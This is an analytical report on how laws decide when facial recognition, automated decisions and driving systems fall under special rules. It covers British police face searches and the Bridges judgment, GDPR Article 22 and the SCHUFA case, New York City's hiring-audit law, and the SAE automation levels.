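British police scan millions of faces a year with live cameras and run hundreds of thousands of retrospective searches, so the two uses can be compared with real figures. The EU's AI Act does not bind British police, and Parliament has never passed a law specifically on facial recognition. The police rely on their common law powers, limited by data-protection, human rights and equality law, one leading court judgment and police guidance. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says that a resident of Croydon in south London, for example, would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's own policies to understand why police may scan faces on their high street.

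### Live, retrospective and phone searches

The Home Office distinguishes three uses of facial recognition, including live use. Ten police forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by December 2025, and an officer decided whether to approach anyone the software flagged.

In a retrospective search, a trained member of staff compares a picture, usually from CCTV or a phone, with the custody photos police take of people they arrest. Forces have been able to do this on the shared Police National Database since 2014. All forces in England and Wales now use retrospective searches, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*.

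The newest kind is "operator-initiated" facial recognition, a phone app that lets an officer in the street check someone's face against the custody photos without taking the person into custody. Two forces were using it in December 2025.

A phone check resembles a live search in its timing, since the person is standing in front of the officer. But the officer chooses one person to check, and the app searches the same kind of database as a retrospective search. This mixture makes phone checks hard to classify under Washington State's warrant rule and the AI Act. The Home Office avoids the problem by giving them their own category, but no statute attaches consequences to it.

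### What the Bridges judgment decided

The leading case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), concerns only live use. On 21 December 2017 South Wales Police parked a van with facial recognition cameras on a shopping street in Cardiff for eight hours. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watch-list, walked within a few feet of it and says he saw no sign or warning. Supported by the human rights organisation Liberty, he challenged the force's use of the technology. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

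The watch-lists that day held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. In other deployments the force also listed people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. Across about fifty deployments, its cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of people the police had no interest in.

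The European Convention on Human Rights allows interference with the right to private life only "in accordance with the law". The judges found that the law did not make clear whom the police could put on a watch-list and set no criteria for where to place the cameras. It left both decisions, which they called the "who question" and the "where question", to individual officers. The judges suggested that deciding who could be on the list might often settle the location too, because police would put cameras where they had reason to expect the people on the list.

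Bridges also won on two procedural points. The force had written its data-protection impact assessment on the mistaken basis that it was not infringing the right to private life. It had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges noted that they had seen no clear evidence of such bias.

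Bridges lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal weighed the technology's potentially great benefits against its effect on him, which it considered minor. This comparison favours the police, because the effect on one passer-by is small however many people walk past the van.

The judgment therefore did not ban live facial recognition or require a warrant, and it left the police to write the missing rules themselves. Its firmest technical requirement was that the system automatically and almost immediately delete the data of anyone who does not match. The force's policy had described this deletion only as a feature of the system, but the judges wanted it to be a binding condition.

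### Whether the reasoning extends to stored photos

The judges said that the appeal concerned only the live system, one of two ways South Wales Police used facial recognition. But they accepted that the more intrusive a police power is, the more precise the law behind it must be, a principle that is not limited to live use. They placed live scanning between two earlier cases, one about the police keeping people's DNA and fingerprints, and one in which the UK Supreme Court had accepted general data-protection law as a sufficient basis for police records of a peace campaigner's attendance at protests.

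The judges gave four reasons why live scanning needs more precise rules than taking photographs or using CCTV:

- The technology was new.
- It processed the faces of large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.
- The law treats biometric data as sensitive.
- A computer did the processing automatically.

The last two apply equally to a retrospective search. The second applies in a different way, because a retrospective search still runs against the photos of millions of people who have nothing to do with the crime. All of them have been arrested at some time, but the Scottish investigative outlet The Ferret reports that the police database includes many people whom police released without charge or courts later cleared. The "who question" therefore also arises for retrospective searches, as the question of whose photos the police may keep and search, which the courts in Bridges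 did not have to answer.

### Rules for live use and for the rest

After the judgment, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance titled *Live facial recognition*. It covers the open use of live cameras to find people on a watch-list. As of May 2024, it expressly excluded retrospective searches. Under the guidance, an officer of at least the rank of superintendent must authorise each deployment in writing. In an emergency, an inspector may do so but must tell a superintendent as soon as practicable, and the superintendent then decides whether the deployment continues.

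The other two uses have no equivalent. If a man steals a jacket from a shop, police in England need a superintendent's written approval to look for him with a live camera. They can search a still of his face against the Police National Database without approval from a judge or any other outside body, and no list of serious crimes limits the search. Montana would forbid that search, and Utah would require a warrant.

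The police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to check an investigation's images against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

Other laws do cover retrospective searches. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police can process biometric data without consent only if doing so is strictly necessary for law enforcement, one of the Act's listed conditions applies, and the force has a policy document in place. These tests are similar to those in the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which the Act put into British law. The equality duty also applies, so a force that never asked whether its retrospective software was biased would be open to the same criticism as South Wales Police.

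The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice probably applies to some retrospective facial recognition searches. The statute behind the Code covers CCTV and any system for "processing or checking" images from it, which seems to include a search with a still from a shop's camera. The definition would be harder to apply to a picture that a passer-by took on a phone. The Code requires police to justify their use of facial recognition and to have a person intervene before any decision that harms someone. But forces only have to "have regard" to the Code, and the commissioner who oversees it cannot enforce it.

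The strictest published conditions apply to searches of passport and immigration photos, which police can ask Home Office staff to run if custody photos do not identify someone. Staff must be satisfied that the police have exhausted less intrusive alternatives, and they may search only for serious crime investigations, national security or the protection of life. These conditions come from a Home Office policy and could change without a vote in Parliament.

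Parliament has set rules for how police take, keep and use DNA and fingerprints. The Home Office acknowledges that the rules for facial images leave more to police discretion and that no body has a specific statutory duty to oversee them.

### Searches, faces and arrests

Police forces scanned 8.6 million faces with live cameras in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* by Liberty Investigates, a reporting unit based at Liberty. They also run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month, or at least 300,000 a year, on the Police National Database, which holds over 19 million custody images. Those figures exclude searches on forces' own systems. The Ferret, citing Home Office data, reports 3,360 retrospective searches in 2014 and 85,158 in 2022, so retrospective use was growing quickly before most forces had a live camera.

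| Unit counted | Live | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a year | About 860 deployments (estimate) | At least 300,000 searches |
| Faces submitted in a year | 8.6 million | At least 300,000 |
| Comparisons between two faces | 86 billion (estimate) | 5.7 trillion (estimate) |
| Arrests | 962 by one force in a year | No national count |

The estimate of 860 deployments assumes 10,000 faces per deployment, the average in South Wales during the Bridges period. The first estimate of comparisons assumes a watch-list of 10,000 people, five times what the South Wales system could hold. The second assumes that every retrospective search runs against the whole database. All three assumptions could be far off without changing which column is larger.

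More than 99 per cent of police facial recognition operations in Britain are retrospective, but about 97 per cent of the faces submitted come from live use. Most comparisons are retrospective, which matters to anyone whose custody photo is in the database. Police compare each of these people with about 25,000 unknown suspects a month, while a commuter who passes a live camera is checked once against a short list.

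A rule triggered only by real-time use would therefore cover most of the people British police scan with facial recognition, but almost none of the searches police run. It would not protect someone whose old arrest photo resembles a thief.

Live and retrospective facial recognition are hardest to compare by arrests. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, recorded 962 arrests as a direct result of live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. By November 2026 it claimed more than 3,000 in two years (Rhodes, 2026, *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026*). For retrospective searches, the Home Office cites only 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. But a retrospective match only gives a detective a name, and the arrest may follow weeks later on other evidence, so it is easy to leave out of a count. German police identified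 about 1.4 people per hundred searches in 2023. At that rate, 300,000 British searches a year would identify around 4,300 people, more than the Met has arrested using live facial recognition in two years. The comparison is rough because the two countries' databases and police reasons for searching differ.

Arrest figures for live facial recognition also vary between sources. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in Essex over 2024 and 2025, or about one for every 19,000 faces. For London, it reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Home Office figures, which show 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026 from one set of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Statewatch's London figure may count only some deployments.

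Not every successful match leads to an arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching the conditions imposed on them. The other 79 were on a list because of past offences. Whether that is a good use of the technology is a "who question" like those the judges raised in 2020.

### Accuracy, bias and wrong matches

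Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the operator usually sets the threshold above which it reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for. A retrospective search returns a list of possible matches, so its accuracy also depends heavily on the person reviewing the list.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the retrospective system that all forces use and its planned replacement. The Home Office used the results to update operator training and decide on upgrades. It acknowledged that with some algorithms a person's age, sex or race can affect the result. It published the test reports alongside the consultation, though the title of Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* suggests they were not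 prominent.

In November 2026 the Home Office described a new retrospective algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" and promised it to forces from 2027 (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Until then, forces will keep running about 25,000 searches a month with the older software. A finding of no bias holds only for the thresholds and pictures tested, so the algorithm would need retesting if forces lowered the threshold to get more leads.

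In the Bridges case, live facial recognition on Queen Street produced ten alerts, and two were wrong. Officers did not intervene over one of them, which implies that they did over the other. Eight were correct, and two led to arrests. An officer who stops the wrong person in the street can often find out within minutes by asking for identification. A wrong retrospective match can go uncorrected for much longer, as it did in Robert Williams's case in Detroit. The Home Office's figures for retrospective searches do not show how many produced a wrong lead.

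### A law based on intrusion

The consultation that opened in December 2025 proposed a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. It covered all three uses, but its questions made no distinction between them. The Home Office reasoned that the law would have to apply to future uses too, and that the degree of interference depends on many factors besides the type of search. Among the factors it listed were:

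- how serious the harm is that police want to prevent or detect;
- whether the person cooperates, and whether police act openly;
- whether the person is the subject of an investigation;
- how many people the search affects, including those in the database;
- whether the government collected the photos for another purpose, such as issuing passports.

These factors can rank searches differently from a real-time trigger. A live camera looking for one kidnapper affects thousands of passers-by but serves an urgent purpose. A retrospective search of every passport photo for a shoplifter affects tens of millions of people who gave their picture for another reason, so it could need higher authorisation than the live camera. This approach has no sharp boundary between live and retrospective searches, so police could not avoid stricter rules just by waiting an hour before they search. Its weakness,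 as with the instruction to "ensure safe driving", is that police and courts must judge each case and may not agree.

The public distinguishes between the three uses. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 people, 97 per cent thought retrospective searches at least sometimes acceptable, against 88 per cent for live searches for suspects and 84 per cent for phone checks. One person in nine thought phone checks were never acceptable, the highest share for any use. This ranking doesn't fit a rule based on the number of people affected, since a phone check involves one person. Respondents may have been imagining an officer demanding to scan their face.

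The government responded to the consultation on 4 November 2026, nearly nine months after it closed, although it had promised a response within twelve weeks. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government committed to creating a statutory framework for police and other public bodies, with specific powers and obligations. A single independent watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing overseers, and could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. A legal code of practice would set standards for police, and a separate code would cover businesses such as shops.

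The scope therefore follows the consultation and covers every type of search. But the most specific limit announced so far fits only live use. The law will require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. That condition answers the "where question" from Bridges, but it does not apply to a detective with a still image, who is not searching an area. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, also described the planned limits in terms of live cameras, saying that she would not expect police to use them over an unpaid parking fine. If the eventual law has detailed conditions for live use and only a general proportionality test for stored photos, then in practice only real-time use will trigger its specific limits.

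### Responses to the proposal

Police and industry figures welcomed the plan. Al Murray, director of the police body PoliceAI, said a clearer framework would help forces adopt the technology consistently. The government was spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, so live use is likely to grow before the new law takes effect.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the direction of the planned law but asked how it will measure necessity and proportionality, which rules Parliament will write and which it will leave to the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. He had also seen police forces' practices differ at recent live deployments, although live use is the only kind with national guidance. A law based on intrusion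 depends more on how necessity and proportionality are measured than a law with a fixed trigger would, because it relies on the proportionality test instead of a definition.

Civil liberties groups want a law but disagree with the government about what it should allow. Liberty (2026) welcomed the commitment to legislate, which it had long called for, but said the safeguards should have come before the cameras. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, objects to live scanning itself. Its spokesperson Jasleen Chaggar called the technology "an indiscriminate tool" at odds with the presumption of innocence, because it scans everyone who walks past. That objection does not apply to a search with one suspect's photo, but Big Brother Watch also complains in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition in general has spread without specific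 legislation.

JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, came closest to the government's approach. It asked for a "technology-neutral" law based on purpose and function, covering any tool that public bodies use to identify, match, monitor or profile people for law enforcement. Such a law would cover tracing a person by their jacket through hours of footage, which Washington's chapter leaves out because the software does not read faces. The consultation had raised the same possibility.

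In Scotland, which runs its own police, the government intends to settle whether live facial recognition is lawful before police start using it, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). Police Scotland already uses facial recognition to search stored photos.

Police use of facial recognition in England is moving ahead of the law. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, at a "Unite the Kingdom" demonstration in London. The new rules will be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November. Until it passes, a force that scans a demonstration live must comply with the Bridges judgment and the national guidance, and get a superintendent's approval. A force that searches footage of the same demonstration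 the next day must meet the general tests of data-protection, human rights and equality law, but there is no national guidance for such searches.

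## Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Unlike rules on facial recognition, which often depend on when the software runs, rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person takes part. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes about someone on its own, such as an automatic loan refusal. Many organisations instead have software score people and an employee approve the result, so the law's reach depends on how much that employee has to do.

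### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affects them. The EU's Court of Justice, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), divides this into three conditions:

1. Someone or something takes a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, meaning the use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's reliability.
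3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

If all three hold, the decision is illegal unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. This applies even if nobody objects. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person put their case to a human and contest the result. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

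The second condition excludes the most. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated if it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, that would exclude a decision in which a clerk glanced at a score and clicked "approve". European regulators rejected that reading in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same view in a case against Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app after software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

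Those drivers had to go to court to find out what the reviewers did. Someone who receives a refusal letter cannot tell whether an employee spent half an hour or two seconds on the file.

### One loan refusal, before and after the SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA case, concerns a private German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sends the resulting score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data-protection authority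 of the state of Hesse declined to act, and she took the authority to court.

Suppose a man applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency's software gives him a low score, and a bank employee sees it and refuses the loan, as the bank almost always does at that score.

| Question | On SCHUFA's view | After the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Which step is the decision? | The bank's refusal | The score itself |
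| Did a human take part in that step? | Yes, the employee | No |
| Does Article 22 apply? | Only if the employee's part was nominal | Yes, to the agency |
| Who must explain how the score came about? | Nobody who knows | The agency |
| Is the scoring lawful? | Under the ordinary data rules | Only if an exception to Article 22 also applies |

The judges accepted the argument in the fourth row. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, the agency would not have to explain it, because the agency would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have to explain the score but generally could not, because it does not know how the agency calculates scores. The judges saw a gap in protection and a risk that companies would divide the work this way to avoid Article 22. They read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score if the lender "draws strongly" on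 it.

That condition was easy to meet in OQ's case. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", and the CJEU accepted this finding without testing it. According to an analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023), the only one of the three conditions in doubt was whether the score was a decision, and the judges settled it by relying on the German court's description of what lenders do.

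The ruling therefore makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores, which a loan applicant cannot see. The same low score counts as a decision when it goes to a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but may not when it goes to a bank that reads each application and often lends anyway.

A bank that builds its own scoring model is a harder case. The judges' argument about a gap concerned three parties, where one knew the scoring logic and another refused the loan. A bank with its own model knows the logic and also decides on the loan, so the gap does not arise in the same form. Someone whom such a bank refuses may have to argue, like the Uber drivers, that the employee's approval was only a formality. That argument concerns the second condition, which the SCHUFA judgment barely discusses because nobody disputed that a computer had produced the score.

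The judgment did not abolish credit scoring. The German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how lenders use a score but not how an agency produces one.

Other rules still apply to scores outside Article 22. The GDPR's general principles, including accuracy and a lawful reason for using the data, apply to any score made from personal data. The AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals and software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, whether or not a person approves the output. The main duties for these systems will not start until December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on such a system,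 even if a human made them.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's council avoided the word "solely" in Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, if employers use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when they screen people for jobs or promotions (American Legal Publishing, 2021). Before using such a tool, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year for differences between the sexes and between racial and ethnic groups. The employer must also post a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice.

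The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then defined the key phrase in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had reached.

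Under the second test, a small change in weighting can determine whether the law applies. Suppose an employer combines a software score, a work sample and an interview. If each counts for a third, the law does not apply, because the score does not outweigh the others. If the score counts for 34 per cent and the others for 33 per cent each, the law applies. The software could have the same effect on who gets hired in both cases, and the applicant would see no difference.

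The rule does cover software that acts early in the process, even when people make the final choice. The department says, for example, that an employer needs an audit if its tool screens CVs and schedules interviews. If software picks the 200 CVs out of 2,000 that a recruiter will read, the employer has rejected 1,800 people on the output alone.

Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reported that many commenters on the draft focused on this narrowed definition. The department wrote in its summary of changes that it had modified the definition "to ensure greater focus". Under the statute alone, a job applicant could have argued that a score with a one-third weight substantially assists the decision, but the rule excludes that argument.

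Local Law 144 does not forbid covered employers to use a biased tool. In one of the rule's hypothetical examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Three quarters of the Hispanic men score above the median, but only a quarter of the Asian women do, which gives the women an "impact ratio" of 0.33 (25 per cent divided by 75 per cent). The employer must publish that figure. Federal discrimination law applies separately, and its rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, however much a human was involved in the decision.

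### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a test of compliance in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. In the test, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
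|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none open at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, which would tend to raise the share found to have posted them.

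The researchers did not call the 5 per cent figure mass disobedience, because an employer for which they found no audit may be obeying the law. It may not use such software, or may use it in a way that the rule leaves out. It may also have sent its notices by email, or hidden its audit so well that the students missed it. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is lawful, because that depends on how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

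Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, emailed the companies on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. One company in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Others published statements that they did not rely "solely" on software, which matters under the GDPR's test but would not take them outside New York's.

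The published audits also look selective. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet professional auditors told the researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Declining can be rational because the city's fines could theoretically reach $547,500 a year at most, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win much more.

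The number of audits had grown by the end of 2024. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find as of early November that year, 44 in all, covering 116 audits. That is still a small number for a city with so many large employers, but there is no way to calculate a compliance rate from it because nobody has a reliable count of how many of those employers use hiring software.

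### What the state's auditors found

A December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". State auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a firm that sells bias audits, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

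The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used.

These 32 companies had all published audits, and the department took their names from lists drawn up by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore measures how carefully the department checked employers that had accepted that the law applied to them, not how many others wrongly decided that it didn't. To learn that, the department would have to ask employers without audits how they use their scores. *Null Compliance* described the department as having no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department had rarely carried them out.

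The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that the recommendations it declined included a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. This was the recommendation most likely to test how employers interpreted the rule.

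The department has changed since then. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities, and the firm recommends that companies list the hiring tools they use. More staff can help the department find violations, but the employer with three equally weighted criteria is not violating the rule.

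### How often reviewers disagree with the software

A human check protects people only if the human sometimes disagrees. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In SCHUFA's case, German banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

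The time reviewers spend can be more revealing. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, an American health insurer, used software to flag claims for doctors to reject. Over two months the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up routine payments. But doctors cannot read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so their signatures added little to the software's work. Similar doubts arise about military officers who approve targets that software recommends.

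Reviewers who rarely disagree with software may still be checking its decisions carefully. If the software is right in 99 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer would overrule it once, almost the same rate as a careless reviewer who never overruled it. A better test is whether reviewers disagree more often when the software is wrong.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether people follow software's recommendations when they are wrong. A child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software to estimate the risk to children reported to its hotline, and a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also used other information they had about the family.

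Call workers in Allegheny County had their own information and a reason to weigh it. A clerk who has only the score has no basis for disagreeing with it, however long he looks at it. The Polish and Pennsylvanian cases therefore do not show that one country's officials are more conscientious than the other's.

### "Meaningful" involvement and "substantial" factors

Lawmakers have since tried to make the trigger depend on the quality of human review. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act thus puts in law what EU regulators had to put in guidelines. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. But the Act also lets companies take most significant automated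 decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions, as long as they inform people and let them contest the result. The tight limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that apply to businesses' automated decisions from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They do not apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions, but the regulator dropped that part after businesses objected. New York City's department had narrowed its definition in much the same way.

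Separate California rules on job discrimination took effect in October 2025 and cover software that merely "facilitates" a hiring decision. An employer whose recruiter reads every file can therefore fall outside the state's privacy rules but still be liable for a discriminatory tool. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an "increasingly complex compliance landscape" for California employers.

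Colorado's 2024 AI law was worded more broadly. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, meaning that their output assisted the decision and could alter it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it after businesses protested.

The table applies each test to two recruiters who use a software score. The first always follows the score without opening the file. The second reads every file and gives the score the same weight as two other criteria.

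| Rule | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered, if a court or regulator finds out | Not covered |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | Covered | Not covered |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered | Not covered |
| California, privacy rules | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Covered | Covered |

As written, the rules all cover a recruiter who only clicks to accept the automated result, and only Colorado's would have covered one who reads before deciding. They also differ in how easily an outsider can prove which kind of recruiter an employer has, and in what the employer owes the candidate afterwards.

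The European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025, in a package separate from the one that delayed parts of the AI Act. The proposal keeps "solely", but turns the right not to be subject to such decisions into a list of cases in which companies may take them. It also makes clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would make the contract exception much easier to use for a lender that approves loans by software. The proposal would weaken the duties on decisions that Article 22 already covers, without changing which decisions it covers under the SCHUFA judgment. For now, the original Article 22 remains in force.

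### The case for a narrow trigger

Businesses object to broad triggers because so much office software assists decisions. New York's statute excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters by name. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commented on a different set of New York City bills in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026). It argued that broad definitions could catch routine tools that pose little risk, and asked the council to concentrate on "clearly defined high-risk uses". The Chamber has an interest in fewer duties. Most people would also count hiring as a high-risk use, so its argument is a weaker reason to exempt the one-third score than to exempt a spam filter.

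Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had responded to Local Law 144 by no longer using the tools at all, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether this was a loss depends on how the tools compared with the recruiters who replaced them. Nobody can make that comparison, because no law makes employers publish the impact ratios of their human recruiters.

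A better defence of the narrow trigger rests on the purpose of Article 22. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's guide, the article protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision" and is closely connected with human dignity. If that is the harm, someone who has had a real hearing from another person has not suffered it, and the law is right to leave the case to the ordinary rules. The narrow trigger also encourages firms to provide that hearing, since a lender that owed the same duties whether or not anyone read the file would have less reason to employ someone to read it.

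This reasoning works only if nominal review doesn't count as human involvement, because otherwise a company could easily avoid the law by having an employee click a button to approve each decision. It therefore supports the British and Californian wording better than a literal reading of "solely". It also doesn't address bias. A recruiter can give every candidate a fair hearing and still be swayed by a score that ranks women lower, which is why discrimination law and New York's audits focus on results.

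To enforce a requirement that human review be "meaningful", regulators would need evidence from inside the firm, such as how often reviewers overturn the software, how long they spend on each case and what information they have besides the score. After the Comptroller's report, New York's department agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. These could produce that kind of evidence, but only for the employers it decides to visit.

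## Driver assistance and the legal meaning of an autonomous vehicle

Human supervision can take a car outside the rules on autonomous vehicles, just as nominal human review can take a computer's decision outside the rules on automated decisions. California requires a permit for a vehicle that drives without human monitoring, but not for one that steers and brakes while its owner supervises. Millions of American cars have supervised systems, while driverless cars run only in company fleets. The permit rules do not cover the most common use, but a federal order requires makers of both kinds of system to report serious crashes.

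### The six driving levels

Engineers classify driving systems with a standard called J3016, which SAE International, a standards body, first issued in 2014.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not drive, though it may give warnings | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Drives and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches constantly |
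| 3 | Drives in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within set limits without needing help | Rides as a passenger within those limits |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Rides as a passenger |

SAE International's *Automated Driving* describes a key distinction between level 2 and level 3. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, a person using a level 2 feature is driving even with their feet off the pedals, while a person using a level 3 feature is not driving even if they are in the driver's seat.

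The levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, so one car can have features at several levels. They do not measure how well a car drives. A level 2 system could handle a whole trip across a city, while a level 3 system might work only in slow motorway traffic. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) imposes no requirements. The levels gained legal force when regulators wrote them into their rules.

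### California's definition and what follows from it

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 38750*, defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It defines an autonomous vehicle as one with such technology at level 3, 4 or 5. A version of the section on LegiScan excludes adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar driver assistance. Because of the words "or monitoring", software that does all the steering and braking falls outside the definition if a person still has to watch it.

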